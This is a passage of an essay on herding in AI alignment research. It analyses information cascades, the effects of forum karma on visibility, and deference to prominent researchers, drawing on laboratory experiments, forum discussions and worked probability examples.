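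In the basic model, signals are bounded, meaning that nobody's signal is strong enough to outweigh a cascade. Smith and Sørensen (2000), as summarised in Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks*, showed that the group eventually settles on the right answer if there is always some chance that a person will receive a signal strong enough to outweigh any amount of agreement.

Early in a cascade, dissent does not require extraordinary evidence. In the earlier example, a researcher should break with the cascade if their contrary evidence is right more than about 75% of the time. But if people know that some of their colleagues have much better evidence, a long run without dissent suggests that the consensus is right, so a later dissenter needs stronger evidence. The result therefore guarantees that the group will eventually reach the right answer, but not that it will do so within a few years.

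Alignment researchers may occasionally have evidence this strong about a narrow claim. A mathematician might find an error in a proof that an agenda depends on, or an engineer might show that a tool gives the same output on a network that has learned nothing. Evidence about whether an agenda will work on systems far more capable than today's is nearly always weaker.

For strong evidence to break a cascade, the person who has it must also act on it, and others must recognise that it is strong. The better-informed students in Strasbourg knew that their signals were more accurate than everyone else's but usually followed the crowd anyway. The organisers of the experiments announced how accurate each person's signal was. Nobody does this in a research field, where an expert who has found a fatal flaw can be hard to distinguish from a crank who only thinks he has.

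### Forming a view takes months

In the basic model, everyone gets a signal for free. If getting one takes any effort or money, theory predicts that cascades start sooner and are wrong more often.

Suppose that signals are again right 70% of the time and the payoffs are the same as before. If Ann assesses the agenda before choosing, her expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so she should pay up to 0.1 for the assessment. Suppose she joins. Bob now thinks the agenda is 70% likely to be promising, so he can expect 0.7 by copying her. If he paid for his own signal, a favourable one would not change his choice, and an unfavourable one would leave him indifferent between joining and not. The signal is therefore worth nothing to him, and he copies Ann without assessing the agenda, as does everyone after him. The whole field follows one person's assessment and is wrong 30% of the time, compared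 with 25% when signals are free.

A more thorough assessment only partly solves this. A signal that was right 80% of the time would be worth 0.05 to Bob, compared with 0.15 if he were choosing first. Ann's choice has cut the value to Bob of a careful investigation by two thirds, even though everyone who came later would benefit from what he found.

Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, tested the prediction by charging participants a small fee for a signal. In theory only the first person should have paid, but many others did too. This is encouraging because their extra signals could inform the rest of the group. However, people's willingness to pay a small fee is a poor guide to whether they would do an assessment that takes three months. Kübler and Weizsäcker also estimated that participants reasoned only a few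 steps about what others were thinking. People who reason this way could easily miss that a predecessor had copied others without buying a signal.

The time and effort needed to assess research is the condition that most clearly makes cascades more likely in alignment. A newcomer with a few weeks before an application deadline cannot replicate the main results of several agendas. She can read summaries, but many other applicants will have read the same ones, so her impression adds little independent evidence.

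### Researchers can change their minds

People in the basic model choose once and never reconsider. Researchers can switch agendas, which should weaken cascades if they keep learning after they join one.

Agranov and colleagues also tested something close to this in another version of their experiment, where participants saw each other's guesses but only their own balls, and could change their guess in every round. They did significantly better than people working alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When everyone could see all the balls and guesses, larger groups did better. This fits a theoretical result that Agranov and colleagues cite, that adding people to a group that sees only choices can speed up learning only so much.

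Researchers who switch agendas lose more than these participants did. An interpretability researcher who moves to agent foundations gives up tools, collaborators and much of her specialised skill. She has also spent her time collecting evidence about interpretability, so she may know little more about the alternative than when she started. The option to revise probably helps most when people can try an agenda for a week or a month before committing to it.

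### Agendas can fill up

In the basic model, the value of joining an agenda doesn't depend on how many people have already joined. But the first researchers to join an agenda may take its most important problems, so each newcomer has less to contribute. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people's choices affect each other's payoffs, this can either strengthen or oppose a cascade.

Suppose that a promising agenda is worth 1 to each of the first two people who join but less to the third. Carol, who arrives third, thinks the agenda is 57% likely to be promising if her signal is unfavourable and 88% likely if it is favourable. If joining a promising agenda is worth between 0.57 and 0.88 to her, she joins only if her signal is favourable, so her choice again depends on her evidence and others can learn from it. If it is worth less than 0.57, she stays out whatever her signal and others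 learn nothing from her choice, but she is free to work on something else.

Falling returns should therefore spread researchers out, even when everyone agrees about which agenda is best. This effect is weak if newcomers can't see how many people already work on an agenda, or if returns rise at first. A larger agenda has better software, more mentors and more people who can review a paper, so the tenth researcher may get more done than the second. These advantages can attract even researchers who judge the quality of the evidence accurately.

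### The version that could apply to alignment

In the textbook cascade, people reason perfectly and see only each other's choices. This describes alignment research poorly, because researchers explain their choices in public, can change direction, and often trust their own judgement too much to ignore it. A looser version is more plausible. It requires that assessments take a lot of work, results arrive slowly, and few people check the published reasons.

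In this version of the cascade model, a few researchers study an agenda closely and write down why they believe in it. Those who come later find the argument reasonable, but checking it would take months and probably wouldn't change their decision, so they join and repeat it in their own papers and talks. The next newcomers see many researchers giving reasons and count each one as a separate assessment. Their confidence grows with the number of people working on the agenda, although the evidence has barely changed, and no decisive result corrects them.

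How well the cascade model fits depends on how often people check claims for themselves, which varies between agendas. Someone who doubts a method for detecting deception in current models can test it on a model with a known hidden goal, perhaps within a few weeks. If the test is public and others accept it, a mistaken herd should not last long. Someone who doubts that the same method will work on a system that can outwit its overseers has no comparable test, so her opinion of the agenda will depend more on who else believes in it. Cascades are therefore more plausible for beliefs about whether an agenda will eventually matter than for beliefs about whether its methods work today.

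## Social proof from forum karma and visible popularity

People in the cascade model use earlier choices to infer what evidence other people had. Social proof can also lead researchers to crowd onto an agenda without such reasoning, because they take visible popularity, such as votes or headcount, as a sign of quality.

Unlike a cascade, social proof gets stronger as the crowd grows. It also works when the people in the crowd have risked nothing. For example, a high score can sway readers even though each upvote takes a second and commits the voter to nothing.

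*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives two reasons why people follow the crowd when they have too many options to examine. Popularity is a convenient guide to quality, and people who choose the same things as their friends have more to talk about. Both reasons apply to a newcomer to alignment, who can't read everything and wants to keep up with the conversation at a workshop.

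Popularity can also affect what people read through ranking, without changing their opinion of it. If a site lists popular posts first, most people read those and never find out whether they would have preferred the others. The order of a list affects what people read even when nobody voted on it. In a comment on AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, one reader recalled using that page to enter the field in late 2021. The first alignment research they tried was *Embedded Agency*, a series on agent foundations, because it topped a list of four introductions. They found it confusing, and at first knew of nothing important to read outside the list.

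### How karma works

LessWrong users vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is the item's karma. Users also earn karma from votes on what they write, and the more they have, the more their own votes count. One click gives a normal vote, and holding the button down gives a strong vote. These are some of the weights in LessWrong's *Vote strength*:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
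|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A strong vote from someone with 10,000 karma counts as much as normal votes from nine newcomers. By default, authors give their own posts a strong upvote, so an established writer's post starts with a higher score than a newcomer's. The effect of strong votes depends on how often people use them. One user who checked six weeks of their own voting on LessWrong had strong-voted on fewer than 2% of comments but on somewhere between 5% and 25% of posts, often to signal that more people should see the post.

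On the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, users can vote separately on whether they appreciate a comment and whether they agree with it. Only the first vote affects the author's karma, according to the forum's manual. A reader can therefore reward a good argument for a conclusion she rejects.

Karma also affects placement. On the EA Forum, newer posts and posts with more karma appear higher on the front page. According to the forum's *Follow and filter topics and an update to the community*, staff push posts about the community itself down the page, and had to change the size of this penalty because karma totals had inflated. LessWrong's front page has a section for popular comments, which readers may come across without having seen the discussion they belong to.

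### Admission to the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum shares its software and database with LessWrong but has separate karma. According to its 2021 FAQ, which is still on the site, about 50 to 100 members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member. The forum is likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited about a person's work. Members' votes also give Alignment Forum karma, as a moderator explained in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*.

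This arrangement could reproduce existing members' tastes, since they influence who joins and which posts rank highly. But non-members can also submit posts, which the AI Alignment Forum puts on LessWrong immediately and decides within three days whether to accept. The four introductions on the forum's list also come from quite different schools of thought, so its founders were evidently not trying to promote a single agenda.

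Neglect caused at least some of the exclusion. A doctoral student working on interpretability recalled in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* that they applied twice in 2020 and never got an answer. They couldn't reply to comments on a post that listed them as an author, so they had to rely on a co-author who was already a member. The moderator explained that for a while nobody had been actively promoting posts or adding members. Interpretability has since become one of the field's largest areas, so the student's difficulty did not reflect a lasting barrier to the topic.

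The forum's founders preferred a website to a journal partly because readers could rate quality, which they likened to peer review. But forum readers usually see a post's current score before they vote, while journal referees normally judge a paper without seeing each other's scores.

### From an early vote to a high score

Suppose two equally good posts, A and B, appear at the same time. A reader with 10,000 karma happens to open A first, likes it and gives it a strong upvote worth 9 points. A moves above B on the front page. Of the next 1,000 visitors, 30% open the higher post and 10% open the lower one, and one in ten of those who open a post gives it a point. A gains 30 points and B gains 10, so A leads by 39 to 10. After another 1,000 visitors, the score is 69 to 20. Of A's 49-point lead, 9 points came from the first vote and 40 came from its higher position.

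Nobody in this example copied anyone, and every voter judged the post fairly. If readers were also more likely to upvote a post that already had a high score, A's lead would grow faster.

A better post doesn't necessarily catch up. If B's readers were twice as likely to upvote as A's, B would gain 20 points per 1,000 visitors while A gained 30, so B would keep falling behind. Because A has three times as many readers, B can close the gap only if its readers are more than three times as likely to upvote. If 40% of B's readers upvoted it, B would overtake A after about 900 visitors.

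Real front pages move older posts down, which stops A's lead from growing indefinitely. But B moves down too, perhaps before enough people have discovered it. Some users also vote in a way that corrects early luck. In a discussion under LessWrong's *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), one user described voting to bring a comment to the score it deserved. If two comments each deserved 10 points but one had 18, this user might strong-downvote that one and leave the other alone. Late readers may do less to correct the order. The LessWrong user who checked their voting history tends to read posts months late, finds the order of the comments more or less fine by then, and sees little point in strong votes.

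A LessWrong exchange from November 2025 shows how the loop might work. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor, posted a comment on *The problem of graceful deference* criticising Eliezer Yudkowsky's strategic judgement. The post's author accused him of careless reading, and another user defended him by citing the comment's 31 karma from 15 votes as a sign that readers found it valuable. Wei Dai questioned this inference. He had noticed that an early strong upvote put the comment in the front page's Popular Comments section, where others may have upvoted it "in a decontextualized way".

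A single strong vote worth 10 points would account for about a third of that score, not counting any effect on the comment's placement. But Wei Dai was guessing about the later votes, and nobody can tell what the comment would have scored without the first vote. Experimenters have addressed this problem by assigning the first vote at random or by running the same market several times.

### Random first votes

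In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported an experiment on an unnamed social news site. They randomly gave some comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone for comparison. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*.

The *Science* paper on social influence bias (Taylor, 2013) found that an artificial upvote on a comment made further upvotes 32% more likely and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. An artificial downvote had no lasting effect on average, because some readers added downvotes while others countered with upvotes, and the two responses cancelled out. The researchers found little evidence that the upvote raised scores merely by attracting more generous voters. The share of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, so at least part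 of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

Because the researchers assigned the first vote at random, the 25% increase in score was due to luck. An increase of that size raises a score of 8 to 10, which is too small to turn a bad comment into a celebrated one. The experiment didn't measure quality independently of votes, so it can't show how often a worse comment outscored a better one.

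The asymmetry between upvotes and downvotes may not hold on other sites. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments and found that a random upvote raised the final scores of posts by about 11% but did not raise those of comments. A random downvote lowered final scores by about 5% for posts and 37% for comments. Early votes affected final scores in both studies, but neither gives a reliable estimate of the effect on LessWrong, where one strong vote can count for more than ten ordinary ones.

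### Parallel music markets

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the researchers treated a song's popularity in this group as its quality. Everyone else was divided among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, and also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads in each world.

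The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs arranged in a grid in random order, then with them listed in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The table combines results from Salganik and Watts with figures from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). Inequality runs from 0, when all songs have the same number of downloads, to almost 1, when one song has them all.

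| | Random order | Most popular first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality when people saw download counts | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Inequality when people chose independently | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average difference in a song's market share between two worlds | 0.8 percentage points | 1.3 percentage points |
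| The same difference between two groups choosing independently | 0.5 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |

With 48 songs, the average market share was 2.1%, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points is large. Sorting the songs made success more unequal and apparently more dependent on luck, although the increase in luck narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The layout also changed from a grid to a column, which may explain part of the difference.

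Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over all eight worlds, the two versions gave very similar results, with a correlation of 0.93. Averaging over many histories therefore removes much of the luck, but this isn't possible for a research field, which has only one history.

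Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that download counts and screen position influenced which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. This fits the example of posts A and B, where placement alone caused the harm. It also suggests that trying more things would help. In a third experiment with 2,930 older participants, visitors who could see the download counts played an average of 7.2 songs instead of 3.5, and success seemed to depend less on luck. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

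### Whether popularity corrects itself

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity rankings of songs partway through an experiment with 12,207 people, so that the least downloaded songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that this kind of recovery is normal. Suppose 15% of people would choose the worse of two options if left alone, but 95% of the first arrivals happen to choose it. If later arrivals give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's, about 55% of them choose it. The next group sees a smaller majority and follows it less, and so on until the better option leads. The worse option stays ahead only if seeing a majority for it produces a majority at least as large.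 Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier experiments, including the music markets, and found that in each one the better options were gaining ground. In a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, the better option eventually won every time.

This is good evidence that social proof alone seldom keeps a bad option on top. But van de Rijt assumes that unpopular options remain as easy to find as popular ones, and forum ranking makes them harder to find. In a simulation of the sorted music market, Krumme and colleagues extended the run from about 2,500 plays to 100,000. The average difference between worlds fell only from 1.2 to 0.8 percentage points, whereas it practically vanished when people chose independently.

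Choosing a research agenda differs from all of these tasks. The participants judged a comment or a song in a few minutes at most, and being wrong had no consequences for them. A listener knows after one play whether she likes a song, so popularity can only waste her time. Someone who reads a post about an agenda still doesn't know whether the agenda will make AI safer, so she may let popularity influence her verdict as well as what she reads. But she also has much more reason to investigate before she commits a year of work, and she can ask people who have tried the agenda.

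### The case for karma

Readers need a filter. The Alignment Forum published about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in its first three years, or nearly two posts a day, and LessWrong publishes far more. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* explains that popularity rankings rest on the idea that good work attracts early approval and then becomes easier to find. When this works, newcomers benefit from the judgement of people who know the field. Without scores, they might choose posts by the author's name instead, which would replace social proof with deference.

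Supporters of weighted voting argue that it gives more say to people with a record of useful contributions. One LessWrong user recalled that part of the aim was to stop waves of newcomers from swamping the site's culture. Critics think the weighting has gone too far. *Revisiting the karma system*, an EA Forum post, raises the concern that a fairly small group can decide what is visible and so worsen groupthink. Its author had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts but already had a strong vote worth 5 points. A commenter on *Vote power should scale with karma* replied that strong downvotes seldom suppress good posts, but conceded that the system could fail if users with high karma represented an old orthodoxy that newcomers wanted to abandon. This case matters most for herding, because users who earned their karma while one agenda was popular would have the most voting power when a rival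 appeared.

Criticism of the field and its leaders can also earn karma. A comment by Wei Dai listing what he considered serious mistakes by Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, reached 31 points. Alignment researcher John Wentworth's criticism of the field's choice of problems also scored highly. In comment threads, separate agreement votes should help such criticism because readers can mark a comment as wrong without lowering its karma.

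Twitter likes are another visible measure of popularity, and forum readers would still see them if the forum abolished karma. Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big machine learning papers on Twitter before the conference. He thinks researchers have less reason to publish at conferences if their standing depends mostly on how many likes they get.

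### The missing link to research choices

No published data appear to connect a post's karma with what its readers later chose to work on. A correlation would not show that karma influenced those choices, because a promising agenda should attract both votes and researchers. A better test would be for LessWrong to randomly vary the placement of posts about different agendas, then track which fellowships and projects their readers applied for.

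Early votes probably affect which agendas newcomers hear about more than which ones they join. Before committing, most will have read further, applied to several mentors and found out who has a place for them. But newcomers can't investigate an agenda they have never come across, so even a small effect on what they read could keep a neglected agenda from getting attention.

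## Deference to prominent researchers

A reader defers when she adopts the judgement of a particular person or group in place of her own. By contrast, a post's score can sway her even if she doesn't know who voted. If many people defer to the same source, they form a herd, even if none of them pays attention to what the others think.

Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, distinguishes adopting someone's view because they probably know better from adopting it because people expect it, as when an employee follows a plan she privately doubts. This section covers only the first kind of deference, since the second belongs with pressure from employers and funders.

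### When deferring is reasonable

Deferring makes sense when someone else knows more, the question takes a lot of work to study, and the person deferring can tell who the experts are. Suppose a newcomer who studied an agenda for three months would judge it correctly 65% of the time, while an expert would be right 75% of the time. Copying the expert is more accurate and saves three months. But if half of the people who look like experts to her are only guessing, the person she copies will be right 62.5% of the time on average. Studying the agenda herself would then be slightly more accurate, though perhaps not by enough to justify three months of work.

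It is often hard to tell who the experts in alignment are, because a theorist who makes claims about AI systems that don't exist yet has no track record comparable to a surgeon's survival rates. Newcomers can still check whether someone's arguments contain visible errors, whether their past arguments held up, and how they answer critics. Cotton-Barratt recommends deferring early on when learning a subject that has agreed measures of progress, but is less sure about subjects that lack them.

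A newcomer might defer to an expert about a fact, such as how likely a method is to fail on more capable models, about which problems deserve attention, or about what to work on herself. The expert's beliefs don't settle the last question, because the answer also depends on the newcomer's skills and on how many people already work on each agenda. Two researchers who accept the same expert's ranking might do more good by working on different agendas than by both joining the top one.

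Deference about what is important probably narrows a field more than other kinds of deference, since it determines which agendas people examine at all. A commenter on *Dangers of deference*, a 2022 post by the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, advised people who explore new ideas to defer mostly about what is worth investigating and then use their own judgement. This keeps their conclusions independent, but if they all defer to the same person about what to investigate, they may all overlook the same agendas.

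### How twenty opinions can count as two

Suppose n researchers each estimate an agenda's value. Each estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors average zero and have the same variance σ², a measure of how large they tend to be. Let ρ be the correlation between any two researchers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

If the errors are independent, the average of the n estimates has an error variance of σ²/n. If they are correlated, the variance is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, because averaging doesn't remove the part of the error that people share. The effective number of independent opinions is the number of unrelated estimates that would give an equally accurate average:

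n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 20 opinions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 5 opinions count as | 20 opinions count as | 100 opinions count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

However many people a newcomer asks, their answers are worth at most 1/ρ independent opinions, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem for estimates with normally distributed errors and called the upper limits "remarkably low". In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) explained the result geometrically and noted that one more correlated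 expert usually adds very little.

Deference can create this correlation while making each person who defers more accurate. Suppose a leader and twenty followers make independent estimates, each with error variance σ², and each follower then averages her estimate with the leader's. This halves the variance of her error. But all twenty followers now share part of the leader's error, so the correlation between any two of their errors is 0.5. The average of their twenty estimates has an error variance of about 0.26σ², roughly five times the 0.05σ² it would have had if they had reported their original estimates.

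The correlation in the formula is between people's errors, not their opinions. Researchers who have each found good evidence for an agenda will agree about it without sharing any errors. An outsider therefore can't tell from agreement alone whether twenty supporters count as twenty independent opinions or two.

Benson-Tilsen points out in *Dangers of deference* that someone who adopts a conclusion without the reasoning behind it can't revise it properly when new evidence arrives. They may also adopt a belief the expert never held. If a well-known researcher works on interpretability because his team has the right skills, his followers may conclude that he considers it the most promising agenda.

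### When the shared source is an AI model

Researchers can measure correlated errors only where they know the right answers, which they seldom do for alignment agendas. Several 2026 papers have measured them in AI models that grade or label text. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of AI judges to check labels for online shopping. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the 21 configurations equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

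*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar lack of independence among judges on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On two of the three datasets, the best single judge beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The panel in *SynthAVE* did outperform each of its members, so combining correlated judges can still help. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges' scores, but these partly reflect judges agreeing because they were right.

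A researcher who asks five AI models which agenda is most promising may therefore get the equivalent of two opinions. If her colleagues ask the same models, the researchers' errors will become correlated even if they never talk to each other. But the tests involved much simpler questions than research strategy, and they didn't measure how often alignment researchers seek or follow such advice.

### When people don't name their source

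Someone who repeats an expert's view without naming the expert sounds like an independent source. Suppose again that independent assessments are right 70% of the time, and that a newcomer hears ten people call an agenda promising. Counting all ten as independent would make her 99.98% confident. But if six of them are repeating Alice, three are repeating Bob, and one did her own assessment, the newcomer has heard only three independent assessments, which justify 93% confidence.

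Now suppose Alice changes her mind and the six people who were repeating her haven't heard. A newcomer who knows where everyone's view came from counts two assessments in favour and one against, so her confidence should fall to 70%. If she doesn't know, she counts ten supporters and one dissenter, and remains 99.95% confident. Laboratory experiments on naive herding found the same double-counting, but here the speakers could prevent it by naming their sources.

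In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that few of the people who stated AI timelines, which are forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive, had worked them out for themselves. Clarke thought everyone's knowledge might come from the same ten or so people.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey of 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong. Respondents could name up to three people or sources they deferred to, including their own independent view. The two most common answers were their own view and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions, so a respondent who consulted all three had fewer than three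 independent sources.

The survey suggests that a few people had a lot of influence, but also that many respondents thought for themselves, or believed they did. One reader of the results admitted to holding a view that had seemed independent but was largely shaped by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts. The respondents were volunteers, and their answers about timelines are weak evidence of how people choose a research agenda.

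### Why one researcher worked on decision theory

In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen describes his own deference in choosing a research agenda. In 2016 he was working on decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose between actions. If someone had asked him why, he would have said that a better theory would show what kinds of agents are possible, and eventually how to set an AI's values. He now wishes he would have said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, and because he found it interesting and was trained in mathematics.

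The longer answer had a real basis. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, includes decision theory among the problems it sets out for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as part of designing highly reliable agents. Benson-Tilsen still considers that explanation true and useful, but he objects that it concealed how much he was relying on Yudkowsky.

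Benson-Tilsen thinks that deference to Yudkowsky led the whole field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He calls this a "distributed correlated failure", in which many people made the same mistake and no one person was responsible for it.

His account is suggestive but limited evidence of herding. It is one person's recollection nine years later, and he also mentions interest and mathematical skill, so he might have chosen decision theory without Yudkowsky's example. His claim about the whole field also depends on whether more advocacy would have worked, which is hard to know even in hindsight.

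Wei Dai objected that people didn't need to defer. He thought Yudkowsky had made several strategic mistakes that were obvious at the time. Yudkowsky had hoped that a small team could win the race to build AI while making it safe, without worrying enough that this would inspire competitors, and had overestimated how quickly people would solve hard problems, including decision theory. Dai had criticised these judgements then, and he thought that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on such questions first.

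Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these questions could take a career to master, and that he couldn't have mastered them as a beginner. He had told dozens of newcomers between about 2016 and 2019 to defer less. He still considered Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but thought that deferring to him had done harm. His post was about reducing the harm from whatever deference remains.

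Dai accepted that he had partly misunderstood the post, but pointed out that it had also said people could keep deferring and still avoid the failure, as long as they said they were doing it. He thought this was poor advice for a case where many people could and should have judged for themselves. He also suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background but worse at choosing between overall approaches, and that people had mistaken the first skill for the second.

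Both have a point. A student in 2016 could not have investigated every strategic question before starting work, but a field with several years and many people could have assigned someone to check the most important ones. Dai's criticisms were public, but the field needed more people to examine them instead of assuming that others had already dealt with them.

### How far to trust Yudkowsky's estimates

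In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people gave too much weight to Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI would kill everyone. He thought they should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

Garfinkel's case rests on Yudkowsky's past predictions:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default.
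- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate he expected a small team with little computing power to make a sudden breakthrough, whereas progress has since depended on huge amounts of computing and data.

Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments about AI risk as nearly conclusive when they still had important gaps. He admitted to choosing unflattering examples and said a full review would be more favorable. He noted that Yudkowsky wasn't asking for deference and had often warned against it.

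The alignment researcher Richard Ngo thought the accuracy of past predictions was the wrong way to judge an original thinker. He argued that people who make no bold claims avoid embarrassing predictions but also contribute few new ideas. He added that judging people by accuracy rewards those who adjust their statements towards what others think, so newcomers would end up deferring to people who were deferring themselves. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had an excellent record on that.

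Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that exact probabilities matter a great deal for some decisions. He guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. If the chance is that high, preventing a deadly pandemic protects humanity's future in only one case in 10,000. If it is below 50%, as Shah believes, preventing the pandemic does so in more than half of cases. A funder would split money between AI and biosecurity very differently depending on whom they trusted.

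Ngo proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence before deferring to him, and deferring to a consistent worldview rather than to one estimate at a time. In his example, the value of funding Yudkowsky's work depends on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks there is a 90% chance that they are, and Ngo a 10% chance. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving it 30% of the weight produces an estimate of 20.5% (0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%), which is about twice Ngo's own, rather than the nine times that complete deference would produce.

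Ngo's distinction supports both deference and caution in choosing agendas. Someone who is good at finding important problems is a sensible guide to what to read, even if his forecasts are too confident. But if newcomers all take their problems from him, they will miss the ones he missed, and correcting his probabilities won't reveal them. Garfinkel's advice would spread influence among more people, though he warned that those who have thought hard about AI risk may be unusually inclined to believe in it.

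### The case for deferring

Newcomers who ignore experts tend to repeat old mistakes. MATS staff worry that the field would fill with "naive, overconfident takes" if nobody learned from experienced researchers, which is one reason the programme has generally not accepted fellows without a mentor. They also worry that everyone might adopt their mentor's views and nobody would question existing agendas.

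In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), Ryan Kidd of MATS described how the programme tried to discourage deference to mentors. Staff told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should understand a mentor's reasoning without automatically accepting it. A month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to submit a plan setting out the danger they were targeting and their project's theory of change. MATS invited speakers who disagreed with each other, and mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups. Several fellows switched mentors when their interests changed.

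Kidd also expected fellows to develop independence by spending far more time with each other than with their mentors. One critic of the policy doubted this, because people may pick up worse ideas from equally inexperienced peers than from a mentor. On this view, some of the naivety MATS wanted to prevent came from too little deference.

Benson-Tilsen's experience suggests that the MATS slogan is hard to follow. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, he recalls mentoring newcomers in several programmes, including MATS, and watching them go round workshops asking established researchers what to work on. He tried to make them see that they were picking up a consensus to defer to, but never really worked out how.

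Telling people to think for themselves can also do harm. An interpretability researcher recalled being told to form an inside view, meaning an opinion based on one's own model of the problem, when entering the field. The researcher thought this meant deciding which agendas were worthwhile before graduating, and nearly gave up on AI safety. Three internships and a job on an interpretability team helped more than thinking alone, though the researcher still deferred to others to some extent. On this account, people form inside views partly by doing research, so they can't always be expected to have one before they start.

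Another alignment researcher described a compromise in which he uses his own view to narrow the options to agendas he finds plausible, and is then much more willing to defer about which of them to pursue. He thinks it would be a mistake for everyone to develop an alignment strategy from scratch. With this method, an expert's reputation can't draw him onto an agenda he has examined and found hopeless. But if everyone lets the same expert make the final choice, all those who find that expert's favourite agenda plausible will still end up pursuing it.

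Deference causes crowding when researchers defer to the same few people, but it can even spread them out if they defer to different experts. Ten newcomers who each commit to a different mentor's agenda will explore more agendas than ten who weigh all the mentors' opinions and choose the agenda with the most support. They may also get more done, since a researcher who splits her time among agendas because she is unsure which is best will make little progress on any of them.

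### Whether saying so would help

Benson-Tilsen recommends three habits that would let people keep deferring with less harm: saying when they are deferring, naming the source of a view when they pass it on, and giving both the estimate they would have made alone and the one they reached after hearing others. Clarke similarly suggested that people discussing timelines could say, for example, that they simply defer to Cotra because she seems to have studied the question most.

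People who say "I'm deferring" let listeners know to give their opinion less weight, but people may not realise they are deferring. One commenter on Clarke's post observed that someone who hears a forecast backed by technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded them, when in fact they trusted the speaker. Others may be unwilling to say so. Another commenter had spent a year asking people whose timelines they relied on and seldom got an answer.

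Naming the source of a view helps more, because it would have let the newcomer in the earlier example see that her ten opinions came from three people, and it would also show critics whom to argue with. Benson-Tilsen suggests that someone who can't defend a borrowed view should refer critics to the person it came from, and that communities should accept this as a respectable answer while expecting more from the people whose views others borrow.

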